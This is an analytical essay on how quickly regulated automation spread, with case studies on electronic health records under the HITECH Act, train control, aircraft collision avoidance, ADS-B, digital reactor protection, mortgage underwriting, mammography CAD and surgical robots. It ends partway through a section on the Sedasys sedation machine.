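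Even the latest figure for doctors is uncertain. ONC reports that 91% used a certified EHR in 2024, while CDC's *NEHRS Results and Publications* gives 83.6% from the same survey. One possible reason is that some doctors don't know whether their system is certified, and the two agencies may treat those answers differently. Both report that 95% use any EHR, certified or not. ONC has since announced that it will stop issuing formal reports on adoption because it regards EHRs as nearly universal.

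### How the HITECH Act paid for adoption

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009 as part of the stimulus law. The act changed what Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people with low incomes, would pay hospitals and doctors, but it didn't legally require them to buy an EHR.

To collect the money, a doctor or hospital needed a certified EHR. Under Medicare, they also had to show "meaningful use" by meeting a set of requirements. In the first stage, for example, doctors had to enter medication orders by computer for more than 30% of their patients on medication, and send more than 40% of eligible prescriptions electronically. The second stage, which began in 2014, raised these thresholds to 60% of medication orders and 50% of prescriptions. It also required clinicians' notes in the record and more electronic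 coordination with other providers.

Medicaid was more lenient and let doctors and hospitals collect payments in their first year just for adopting, implementing or upgrading a certified system. By October 2018, it had paid $7.2 billion for those steps and $5.9 billion for meaningful use, according to CMS (2018), the agency that runs Medicare.

Medicare paid each doctor up to $44,000 over five years, starting with $18,000 in the first year. A table from AAFP, the family doctors' association, shows that a doctor who started in 2012 could collect the full amount, one who started in 2014 could collect $24,000, and one who waited until 2015 would get nothing. Medicaid paid up to $63,750 over six years to doctors with enough Medicaid patients, and they could start as late as 2016.

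For hospitals, the law firm Baker Donelson's *Financial Incentives for the Adoption and Use of Electronic Health Records* (2009) gives Medicare's formula:

Payment = (base amount + discharge amount) × Medicare share × transition factor

The base amount was $2 million, and the discharge amount rose with the number of patients the hospital treated. The Medicare share reflected how much of the hospital's care Medicare covered. The transition factor shrank each year, so the payments ended after four years. In 2015, Medicare began to cut its ordinary payments to doctors and hospitals that had not shown meaningful use.

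Hospitals reacted quickly. CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Active Registrations* (2018) shows that 3,077 hospitals registered in 2011, 62% of all that had registered by September 2018. By then the government had paid $38.4 billion. Hospitals received $21.8 billion of this, an average of about $4.3 million for each of 5,007 hospitals, and nearly all the rest went to doctors and other professionals in medical practices.

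### How much of the growth did the payments cause?

Hospital adoption sped up when the payments began, but it might have sped up anyway. Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible, so Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) estimated the payments' effect by comparing them with ineligible hospitals, such as psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, which bought EHRs in the same years.

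They compared the two groups before the programme (2008–2010) and after it began (2011–2015), using the hospital association's survey. There were more than 4,200 eligible hospitals, according to HealthExec's *HITECH ACT boosted EHR adoption in hospitals*. Fierce Healthcare reports all four growth rates:

| Average yearly increase in the share with an EHR | 2008–2010 | 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
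| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Annual growth in adoption rose by 11.0 percentage points among hospitals eligible for HITECH payments and by 3.2 points among ineligible hospitals. The increase among ineligible hospitals is an estimate of what would have happened without the payments, so the difference, about 7.8 points a year, is the estimated effect of HITECH. That is 55% of the growth among eligible hospitals from 2011 to 2015.

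This calculation assumes that, without HITECH, growth would have risen equally in both groups. That's questionable, because a psychiatric hospital has different needs from a general hospital. Eligible hospitals were also already approaching the steep part of the S-curve, where growth speeds up without any new cause, while adoption at ineligible hospitals was barely increasing.

The hospital series provides a rough check. If basic EHRs had kept spreading along the logistic curve of 2008–2010, they would have reached about 44% of hospitals in 2015, a gain of 5.7 points a year. Adler-Milstein and Jha's method implies that eligible hospitals would have gained 6.4 points a year without HITECH. They were gaining 3.2 points a year before it, and the annual gain at ineligible hospitals rose by another 3.2 points. Both estimates are less than half the 14.2 points a year that eligible hospitals gained,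 so the S-curve alone can't explain the jump.

The true effect could also be larger than the estimate. Some hospitals may have started buying systems after HITECH became law but before the payments began, which would raise the "before" figure. Ineligible hospitals may have benefited too, because suppliers improved their products to serve the subsidised market.

The study estimates the effect of HITECH as a whole. Eligible hospitals faced payments, future penalties and certification rules at about the same time, and the law also funded training and technical help, so the study can't show what a smaller payment or a penalty alone would have achieved. But Adler-Milstein told Health Data Management, in *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, that the effect was especially clear at for-profit hospitals, which fits the idea that money mattered.

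The payments were an expensive way to speed up adoption. An extra 7.8 percentage points a year for five years comes to 39% of eligible hospitals, or roughly 1,600 to 2,000. Hospitals received $21.8 billion, which is about $11 million to $13 million for each additional hospital with an EHR in 2015. The government had to pay every hospital that qualified, including those that already had an EHR or would have bought one anyway.

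The contrast is even starker for psychiatric hospitals, which got no payments from either insurer. ASTP found that their share with a basic EHR rose only from 7% to 15% between 2008 and 2015, while the share of general hospitals rose from 12% to 84%. In 2024, 68% of mental health and substance use treatment facilities used only an EHR, and another 25% combined one with paper (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Data Brief*). These figures include clinics and use a looser definition, so they aren't directly comparable with the psychiatric hospital figures. But they suggest that a lack of payments delayed adoption in mental health care rather than preventing it.

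The payments had a less obvious effect on doctors. The share with any EHR rose by about five percentage points a year from 2004 to 2010 and seven a year from 2010 to 2015. The share with a basic EHR rose by about four points a year from 2006 to 2010 and only five a year after that. By 2015, 78% of doctors had a certified EHR but 54% had a basic one. Certification didn't require some of the functions in the basic definition, such as viewing scan results. Doctors probably bought systems that qualified for the payments, which were not always the more complete ones.

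### Electronic prescribing

Congress had already tried a smaller incentive, for electronic prescribing alone. A 2008 law gave doctors who sent prescriptions to pharmacies electronically a 2% bonus on their Medicare fees in 2009 and 2010. The bonus then shrank, and Medicare began cutting the fees of doctors who did not prescribe electronically, by 1% in 2012 and 2% by 2014.

Surescripts, the network that carries most electronic prescriptions in the United States, counted 7% of doctors prescribing through an EHR in December 2008 and 70% in April 2014. The logistic curve through those points has a 10–90 time of about seven years, nearly the same as for hospitals' basic EHRs after 2010. The counts come from records of doctors using the network, not from surveys. However, they can't isolate the effect of the bonus, because HITECH offered doctors much more money and its meaningful-use tests also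 required electronic prescribing.

### Having a record system and using it

Hospitals acquired the right to use EHRs well before they used them fully. In 2011, 72% had a certified EHR, but 28% had all the basic functions working in at least one unit. A "comprehensive" EHR has more functions, including advice on drug doses, all working in every unit. ASTP found that 8.8% of hospitals had one in 2011 and 40% did in 2015. Adoption of basic EHRs had passed each of those percentages a little over three years earlier.

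Doctors' offices showed a similar gap. In 2012, 72% of doctors had some kind of EHR, but only 24% had a "fully functional" one, according to HealthExec.

Exchanging records took longer still. In 2015, 96% of hospitals had a certified EHR, but HealthLeaders reported that only about half could view records from outside providers electronically. By 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, 76% could send, receive and find outside records and integrate them into their own systems.

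By 2025, electronic exchange had still not replaced mail and fax. The share of hospitals that sent records through national networks rose from 35% in 2018 to 75% in 2025, but the share that sent some by mail or fax also rose slightly, from 71% to 73%. Hospitals still had trouble matching records to the right patient, partly because Congress, citing privacy, had blocked work on a national patient number. Only 13% of family doctors said that medication information from outside their practice usually arrived automatically and was easy to find and reconcile with their own records.

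EHRs also did not free doctors from paperwork. In 2024, about four in ten family doctors said they spent three to four hours a day outside office hours documenting care in their EHR. This figure comes from a questionnaire that more than 8,000 doctors had to complete to keep their certification, so it avoids the problem of low response. But the doctors estimated their own time, and no comparable figure exists from when they used paper charts, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the work the EHR created.

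A useful function can also save no work if the process around it stays the same. Doctors often need an insurer's permission before they prescribe a drug or order a procedure. In the same survey, 61% of those who could often request this permission within their EHR called the effort substantial, compared with 63% of those who couldn't at all.

Supporters of HITECH expected fewer medical errors and duplicate tests, but the adoption figures don't show whether patients got better care. When Jha announced the 2017 study, he wrote that using the records to improve care would be "the hard part". In Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein acknowledged the money might not feel well spent yet, but predicted that it would in another decade.

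### Indonesia's deadline

A 2022 Indonesian regulation required all health facilities to adopt electronic medical records and connect them to a national data platform, SATUSEHAT, by the end of 2023. At first, facilities that missed the deadline risked only a written warning. During 2024, they could also have their accreditation downgraded or revoked, and by the end of that year they could lose their business permits.

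Satrio and Aqid (2025), in *Deadline-Chasing in Digital Health*, tracked how many clinics and independent practices registered with one supplier of electronic record systems. The number grew from two in April 2022 to 3,533 in December 2024, or 8.9% of the 39,852 eligible facilities in the country. This percentage doesn't measure national adoption, because other suppliers also served these facilities. In two districts where the supplier surveyed clinics, about a fifth of those that gave a reason for not adopting its system said they already had another one.

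The timing of the registrations is more informative, because they should have surged around the deadlines if the mandate had been the main reason to adopt. Satrio and Aqid found only small, local increases in registrations, which otherwise followed their earlier trend. Their logistic fit levels off at about 4,100 facilities, so the supplier was close to its projected ceiling with only a tenth of the market. The deadlines may still have sent clinics to its competitors.

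Outreach also had limited results. The supplier contacted 1,150 clinics in three districts during a government campaign, and 126 of them, or 11%, became active users of its system. Clinics worried about data security, moving their old records and getting technical support. Some had too few patients to justify the effort. Satrio and Aqid recommend more training and support, and payments for clinics with few patients.

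## How long did automation take in railways, aviation and nuclear plants?

Indonesia could set a deadline for its clinics because suppliers already sold the record systems the clinics needed. In railways, aviation and nuclear power, one failure can kill hundreds of people, so an authority must certify safety equipment before operators rely on it. An operator that has the money for a new system and is legally required to install it may still wait years for permission to use it.

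### Positive train control

Positive train control slows or stops a train if the driver is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a closed stretch of track. It tracks each train with satellite navigation, digital radio and trackside signals, according to PBS's *Railroads show little progress on key safety technology*. The driver does everything else.

Federal accident investigators had urged railroads since about 1970 to install systems like positive train control. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had an early version on part of its Boston–Washington line from 2000, but most railroads had none. In September 2008, a commuter train ran through a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress passed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain highly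 toxic chemicals.

In 2015 Congress gave the railroads three more years to install positive train control. In 2016 some had not yet equipped any locomotives or put up any radio towers. *Positive Train Control* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that about half of the 40 railroads concerned were still installing equipment in mid-2018. Only four told the U.S. Department of Transportation that they had finished by the end of that year. The others could apply for an extension to 2020 if they had met conditions such as starting tests on trains in regular service. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) counted 223 miles still without the technology in September 2020, and on 29 December it announced that the technology was running on all 57,536 required route miles.

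Much of the delay came after the railroads had installed the equipment. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* lists 41 railroads under the law, including seven large freight companies, Amtrak and 28 commuter lines. Many of them run trains on each other's tracks, so a locomotive from one company had to work with another company's system. Each railroad also had to test its system in the field and then on trains in regular service. GAO warned in 2018 that as many as two-thirds of the commuter railroads might not have allowed enough time. By 2020, GAO was reporting that tight schedules had worsened problems with software and suppliers.

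At the end of 2018, ten years after the law passed, 4 of 41 railroads (10%) had fully adopted the system. Two years later, all of them had. Counting by railroad makes the change look more sudden than it was, because the count leaves out a railroad until its last mile is working, and Amtrak and the largest freight companies were well ahead of the rest in 2018. Counted by route mile, the rise would start earlier and take longer.

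### Collision avoidance in aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about other aircraft. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby planes and uses the replies to estimate how soon they will come closest. The full version, TCAS II, first alerts the crew to the traffic and then, if a collision is near, tells them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that they don't give the same instruction. TCAS II only advises, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre. But following the advice can take a plane off the path cleared by air traffic control, according to slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

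Airlines and officials had wanted a collision-avoidance device since two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Congress required it only after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986. A 1989 FAA rule gave airlines until 30 December 1991 to fit TCAS II to aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats. A later FAA history gives the deadline as 31 December 1993, so it moved by two years. If airlines met the revised deadline, adoption rose from 10% to 90% in less than five years, although more than three decades had passed since the Grand Canyon collision.

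The regulators kept changing the software after airlines had installed it. Version 6.04a, which American airlines had to install by December 1994, reduced nuisance alerts. Version 7.1 replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", which the FAA considered clearer. International rules gave airlines until 2017 to put that version into older aircraft. AeroSafety World (2011) reported about 25,000 units in service, so a change in wording meant updating thousands of certified devices.

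### ADS-B position broadcasts

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) replaces radar as the main way of tracking aircraft. With ADS-B Out, each plane determines its position by satellite and broadcasts it to controllers. This gives controllers better information but leaves every decision to them and the pilots. ADS-B In, which brings traffic and weather data into the cockpit, is optional.

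The FAA began trying ADS-B on small aircraft in Alaska in about 2000. In May 2010 it published a rule that gave owners almost ten years, until 1 January 2020, to install ADS-B Out if they wanted to fly in most controlled airspace. NBAA, the business aviation association, warned its members that without ADS-B Out they could no longer fly into the largest metropolitan areas.

Most aircraft owners waited to install ADS-B equipment. The FAA expected about 3% of major airlines' aircraft and 10% of general aviation aircraft (mostly private and business planes) to have it by late 2014, according to AOPA's *Watchdog report highlights problems with NextGen mandate*. By June 2019 the shares were 76% for commercial operators and 44% for general aviation, according to General Aviation News' *Only 44% of GA aircraft equipped with ADS-B* (2019). About 30,000 of the 73,421 compliant aircraft had become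 compliant in the previous 13 months.

A logistic curve through the two commercial figures takes about four and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. It passes 10% early in 2016, nearly six years after the rule. The same calculation for general aviation gives about ten and a half years, though the deadline would have cut that short. Both are rough estimates because the categories changed between the two reports. The 2014 figure covers only major airlines. In his 2019 letter, Scovel, the transport department's inspector general, measured at least the piston-engined planes against the number that the FAA expected to be equipped.

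Owners had reason to wait, since they paid for equipment that mainly helped controllers. In 2014 the inspector general put the programme's benefits at $5.9 billion, less than the $6.5 billion that taxpayers had already spent. Aviation Today's *New Report Outlines Avionics Equipage Issues for NextGen* (2016) also reported that there were few certified devices to buy and too few workshops to install them. The FAA offered a $500 rebate to as many as 20,000 owners of piston-engined planes and kept the 2020 deadline. Less than two weeks before the deadline, McMillin's *ADS-B Equipage Rates Jump, But Access Issues Remain, Audit Says* described an audit which found that most operators who used the affected airspace planned to comply.

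### Why digital reactor protection is hard to certify

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor without waiting for an operator's approval. At Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina, each of the three reactors has a protection system with four separate channels that check readings from the plant. If any two channels detect a reading past its safe limit, the system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction. In an accident, a second system injects cooling water and seals off the reactor building.

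Oconee's analogue electronics had done all this since the 1970s. Switching to computers didn't let the system do anything more on its own, but a single software bug could now disable all four channels.

To see why extra channels don't help, suppose that each one fails in one emergency out of 1,000, independently of the others. At least three must fail together to prevent a shutdown, and the probability of that is about

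4 × (0.001)³ = 4 × 10⁻⁹

or four in a billion. Now suppose that all four channels run the same program, and that it has a bug that stops it from working in one emergency out of 100,000. The probability of failure rises to about one in 100,000, or 2,500 times as high. Adding a fifth channel with the same program would leave that figure unchanged.

Testing alone isn't enough either. To be 95% confident that such a bug causes a failure no more than once in 100,000 emergencies, engineers would have to simulate about 300,000 realistic emergencies without a failure. Regulators therefore also want evidence of how the engineers wrote and checked the software, and often a backup that doesn't depend on the software. Britain required a hard-wired backup at its Sizewell B plant, and Finland required one at Olkiluoto 3. In its application for Oconee, Duke promised separate systems to start the emergency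 cooling.

### Certification step by step at Oconee

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first approved the basic equipment, and in May 2000 it accepted a digital system called Teleperm XS for use in American plants. The French company Areva later supplied this system to Oconee. Each plant still needed its own approval, because engineers had to write software for its particular sensors, pumps and limits.

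Duke's management approved the project in 2003, and the company applied for a licence change in February 2005, according to the NRC's *Duke Power Company LLC, Oconee Nuclear Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2006). It withdrew the application in June 2006. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC wanted to review the finished documents, but Areva was still designing the software and hardware.

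Duke tried again in January 2008. It asked for approval within a year so that it could convert one reactor each autumn from 2009 to 2011 (Baxter, 2008, *License Amendment Request for Reactor Protective System/Engineered Safeguards Protective System Digital Upgrade*). The review took two years. Duke sent 142 documents and 16 supplements, and NRC staff carried out four audits, two of them at Areva's test site in Germany.

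H.M. Hashemian, who runs a nuclear instrumentation company, put most of the blame on Duke and Areva in Nuclear Engineering International. They had departed from the NRC's long-standing guidance without supplying enough information to justify the alternatives. For example, Areva wanted to check the software with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed. The NRC added to the work by issuing new guidance during the project. The approval of Teleperm XS was also eight years old and out of date, so Duke had to explain every change Areva had made since.

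Duke used part of the wait for installation to train staff and run site tests. *Implementation Phase of the Digital I&C Upgrade to Oconee Nuclear Station* (Ray, 2011) reported that, two months before the first conversion, Duke had finished testing the equipment at the plant and had modified its control-room simulator to match. Operators were practising on the simulator, and technicians were qualifying on a working copy of one channel. Staff were still writing the operating and maintenance procedures.

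Duke could install the equipment only while a reactor was shut down for refuelling. Approval came a year late, so Duke missed Unit 1's autumn 2009 shutdown and had to wait until spring 2011. It then finished Unit 3 in 2012 and Unit 2 in December 2013, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

| Stage at Oconee | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| NRC reviews first application | February 2005 – June 2006 | 16 |
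| Duke and Areva prepare a new one | June 2006 – January 2008 | 19 |
| NRC reviews second application | January 2008 – January 2010 | 24 |
| Duke prepares and installs first system | January 2010 – June 2011 | 17 |
| Duke installs the other two | June 2011 – December 2013 | 30 |

The NRC had an application to review for 40 of these 106 months (38%). A faster review would have helped, but the design work before it and the wait for shutdowns after it would have remained. The table omits the two years Duke spent preparing its first application.

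### Limerick in 2026

Few American plant owners seem to have been eager to follow. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) found companies reluctant to be the first to take a protection system through the NRC's new, streamlined review, because they saw regulatory and financial risks. The federal government agreed to share the cost of a trial at Limerick, Constellation's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania.

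The Limerick project is more ambitious than Oconee's. It combines several controls in a single digital system, including those for shutting down the reactor, cooling it in an emergency and isolating it. A second system on a different computer platform can perform some of the same functions if the first one fails. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) says that this second system will also automate some safety operations, so operators will delegate slightly more to automation than they do now.

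Constellation applied in September 2022 and got approval 39 months later, on 2 January 2026. That is 15 months longer than the NRC spent on Oconee's second application, despite the streamlined process. The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) lists 30 supplementary letters. In one, Constellation replaced the whole application because it had accidentally put confidential information in the public version.

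Meanwhile, NRC inspectors checked the work of the supplier, Westinghouse. They traced requirements such as response times from the licence application through the software design to the final tests (Bollock, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Westinghouse Electric Company No. 99900404/2025-201*). They also checked that Westinghouse had corrected earlier failings, including one about whether a parts supplier used accredited laboratories to calibrate its instruments.

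Constellation still has to install the system. Unit 1 shut down for refuelling in spring 2026 and returned to service after 23 days, according to Core Content's *Limerick 1 completes Spring refuel in 23 days, caps 731-day B2B run* (2026), a post on a forum for nuclear workers. In July, Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026) still referred to installation as a future event. The reactor had run for two years between shutdowns, so the next opportunity to install the system should come in about 2028.

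Waiting also makes the project less profitable. Schumacher gives illustrative estimates of $70 million to $120 million for the capital cost and 12 to 15 years for the savings to repay it. Constellation (2026) puts the cost at $167 million, though that figure may cover more work. Unit 1's licence expires in October 2044, so a system installed in 2028 would have about 16 years to repay its cost, and one installed in 2030 would have about 14.

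Many plants have converted individual systems to digital, but NRC (2026) says that much of the American fleet still relies on analogue controls. If only Oconee's three reactors have replaced their whole protection system, then about 3% of a fleet of more than 90 has done so in the quarter-century since the NRC accepted the equipment. By 2010, plants in France, Germany, Japan and several other countries already had fully digital protection systems.

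### What the mandates changed

| System | Role | Rule or approval | First target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | Intervenes | Law, 2008 | End of 2015 | Complete in December 2020 |
| TCAS II | Advises | Rule, 1989 | End of 1991 | Deadline moved to end of 1993 |
| ADS-B Out | Informs controllers | Rule, 2010 | January 2020 | Deadline kept |
| Digital protection, Oconee | Controls | Licence, 2010 | 2009–2011 | Installed 2011–2013 |
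| Digital protection, Limerick | Controls | Licence, 2026 | – | Not yet installed in July 2026 |

Two of the three mandates were not met by their first deadline, but adoption rose quickly once it reached 10%. Going from 10% to 90% took at most two years for railroads, less than five for TCAS on large airliners and about four and a half for ADS-B on commercial aircraft. Utilities replacing relays as they wore out would need about 24 years. Digital reactor protection, which US law does not require, has probably not reached 10% of American reactors.

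Mandates did much less to shorten the take-off lag. Congress ordered positive train control and TCAS only after fatal collisions, decades after people first asked for them. Even then, railroads needed ten years to reach 10% adoption, partly because they had to develop and test systems that worked together. With ADS-B, the lag came from the long deadline, since aircraft owners who had until 2020 gained little by buying in 2012.

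The comparison probably overstates the effect of mandates, because legislators tend to require technologies that are nearly ready. Nuclear plants also differ from aircraft in ways unrelated to mandates. A manufacturer can sell the same TCAS unit for thousands of planes, whereas Duke and Constellation each had to design and defend a system for one plant. A legal deadline would not have changed that, but it would have stopped them from keeping the old equipment.

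How much authority a system has doesn't explain the delays. Reactor protection systems have the most authority, but their analogue versions already had it. Of the three mandated systems, only positive train control can overrule a person at the controls, and GAO traced its late-stage problems to software, suppliers and the time needed for testing.

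## Which automation spread quickly under regulation, and which failed?

Automation of reactor protection, train control and hospital records took decades to accelerate, but a history of only such slow cases would make every regulated industry look slow. Grübler's averages leave out failures, which makes wide adoption look more likely than it is.

The size of that second error is easy to calculate. The chance that a new technology will be in wide use within ten years is

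P(wide use within ten years) = P(it ever spreads) × P(it takes under ten years, if it spreads)

Suppose that half of all approved devices ever spread, and that 60% of those take less than ten years. An approved device then has a 30% chance of spreading in less than ten years, but a forecaster who had studied only the successes would say 60%. Failures leave few records, so the share of devices that spread is much harder to estimate than the share of successes that took less than ten years.

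### Automated mortgage underwriting

Underwriting a mortgage means judging whether the borrower is likely to repay it. In the early 1990s, American lenders still did this mostly by hand. Many followed the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each released an automated underwriting program, Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector respectively. A loan officer typed in details of the borrower and the loan. If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*). If it returned "caution", a human underwriter had to examine the application and could still approve it.

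In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system. Use rose sharply in 1998, when a refinancing boom brought lenders more applications than their underwriters could easily handle. By 2001 it had levelled off at about 60% of the loans the two companies bought, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025). If that level is the ceiling, use grew from 10% to 90% of it in less than six years. Freddie Mac had expected 80% to 85% of loans to go through the systems, but both companies began to let some large lenders use other systems. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) includes lenders' own systems and puts the automated share of all home mortgages at about two-thirds by 2002.

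Raw volumes are a less reliable measure of adoption than share of loans. Loan Prospector assessed 38,248 loans in 1995, 2.07 million in 1998 and 9.5 million in 2003, according to Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003*. Volume grew by 16% in 2003, long after the system's share of loans had levelled off, because Americans were refinancing in record numbers.

Lenders paid about $400 per Loan Prospector approval in late 1995. Freddie Mac claimed that the software cut closing costs by $300 to $650 a loan, according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*. But one lender told a trade journal that the fees cancelled out any saving. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that early users closed loans only about four days faster. The assurance that Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae would buy the loan was probably more valuable.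 Lenders needed nothing like FDA approval to start, and the programs ran on desktop computers, although connecting them to lenders' other systems was expensive.

The software also judged risk better than people did, at least in a test that Freddie Mac ran on about 1,000 loans it had already bought. Its staff scored 700 of them in a few hours, using a one-page worksheet based on the same kind of statistical model. Human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method rejected about half the loans, but often different ones. Over the next three years, the loans the worksheet rejected went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those it passed, while the loans the underwriters rejected did no worse than those they approved. Foote and colleagues report that Loan Prospector itself also beat the underwriters on these loans. However, Freddie Mac had an interest in the result,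 and the loans all came from a single lender.

Automated underwriting let borrowers get larger loans. Loan Prospector sometimes accepted applicants whose debt payments would take 72% of their income, when the usual limit was 36%. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that this pushed up house prices and may have contributed to the early stages of the housing boom. Foote and colleagues instead attribute the boom of the 2000s to expectations of rising prices. They disagree partly about how quickly the software spread. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan argue that the earlier study by Foote and colleagues assumed lenders had adopted the software immediately, and that the software's gradual spread better matches the rise in house prices.

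Automated underwriting spread more slowly among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. Officials told Inside Mortgage Finance, for its article *AU systems take hold in government market*, that lenders had used it for 29.9% of these loans in 2000, about half the share at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A radiologist then decides whether any of them needs further tests. The FDA approved the first CAD product in 1998, after promising results on selected sets of mammograms.

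In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for less than 5% of American screening mammograms, and a forecaster might reasonably have counted it as a failure. Medicare increased what it paid for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. A logistic curve through those two points rises from 10% to 90% in just under eight years, although the first figure covers all women and the second only those on Medicare. By 2016, more than 92% of facilities with digital mammography had CAD, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*.

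Medicare paid about $7 extra per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid over $20. At roughly 26 million examinations a year, this added up to more than $400 million. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the dramatic rise in use to the extra payment. *A review of the current state of the computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) systems* also lists higher profits from breast imaging among the reasons for adoption. But facilities were replacing film with digital mammography in the same years, which made CAD easier to use because they no longer had to scan each film. Nobody compared facilities that received the payment with facilities that didn't, as Adler-Milstein and Jha did for hospital records, so it is unknown how much of the rise was due to the payment.

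CAD spread before anyone knew whether it helped patients. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice, which covered 222,135 women at 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002. At the seven facilities that adopted CAD, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by 20%. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adoption and 4.20 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the study could have missed a real improvement in detection. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a 2011 follow-up that again found more women called back for tests and no gain in sensitivity, the share of cancers radiologists catch.

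Lehman and colleagues examined a far larger sample of 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, and used cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. The radiologists had used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
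| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD (83.3% compared with 89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases. But they suggest a plausible mechanism, that radiologists more often overlook a visible cancer if the software hasn't marked it. CAD also produces many false alarms. Even on the most optimistic estimate of its accuracy, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

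Other studies were more favourable. In AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, the radiologist Gromet reported that CAD helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small increase in callbacks. His study compared mammograms from different periods, so other changes could have affected the result. A British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 31,057 women. One reader with CAD performed about as well as two readers without it, according to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*. That supports using CAD to replace a second reader, but most practices in the United States had only one reader, and facilities there were adding CAD to the work of a radiologist who would have read the mammogram anyway.

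Computer-aided detection (CAD) software was already routine by 2015, when Fenton wrote a commentary calling for Medicare to stop covering it. *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, in The Hospitalist, adapted that commentary.

### Robot-assisted surgery

The da Vinci surgical robot, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, spread about as quickly as CAD. A surgeon moves hand controls at a console, and the robot's arms repeat the movements with small instruments inside the patient. The robot makes no decisions, so it belongs at the bottom of the scale of delegated authority.

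The FDA cleared Intuitive's surgical robot for general keyhole surgery in 2000 and for prostate removal the following year. To get clearance, Intuitive had to show that the robot was substantially equivalent to devices already on sale, but not that patients recovered better. In the surgical logs that American urologists submitted for certification, the robotic share of prostate removals rose from 8% in 2004 to 67% in 2010. A logistic curve through those two points takes a little over eight years to rise from 10% to 90%.

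Hospitals typically paid $1 million to $2.5 million for each surgical robot, plus the cost of maintenance and of instruments that they had to replace after a few operations. Medicare paid them no more for a robotic operation than for an ordinary one. But a robot helped a hospital attract patients and surgeons. Prostate removal by ordinary keyhole surgery is difficult, and the robot's jointed instruments made it easier to stitch in a confined space. The robot also fitted into existing operating theatres, and surgeons could bill for an operation that insurers already covered.

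Patients generally lost less blood and went home sooner after robotic prostate removal than after open surgery. Evidence on longer-lasting effects came after most American prostate removals had become robotic. An Australian trial published in *The Lancet* in 2016 randomly assigned 326 men to robotic or open surgery and found no significant difference in urinary or sexual function after 12 weeks.

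### Sedasys

Sedasys was a machine for sedating patients during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It gave them propofol, a fast-acting sedative, and controlled the dose based on their blood pressure, blood oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and responses to sounds. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed it for doctors and nurses who weren't anaesthesia specialists. The FDA approved it in 2013, and the company withdrew it in 2016.

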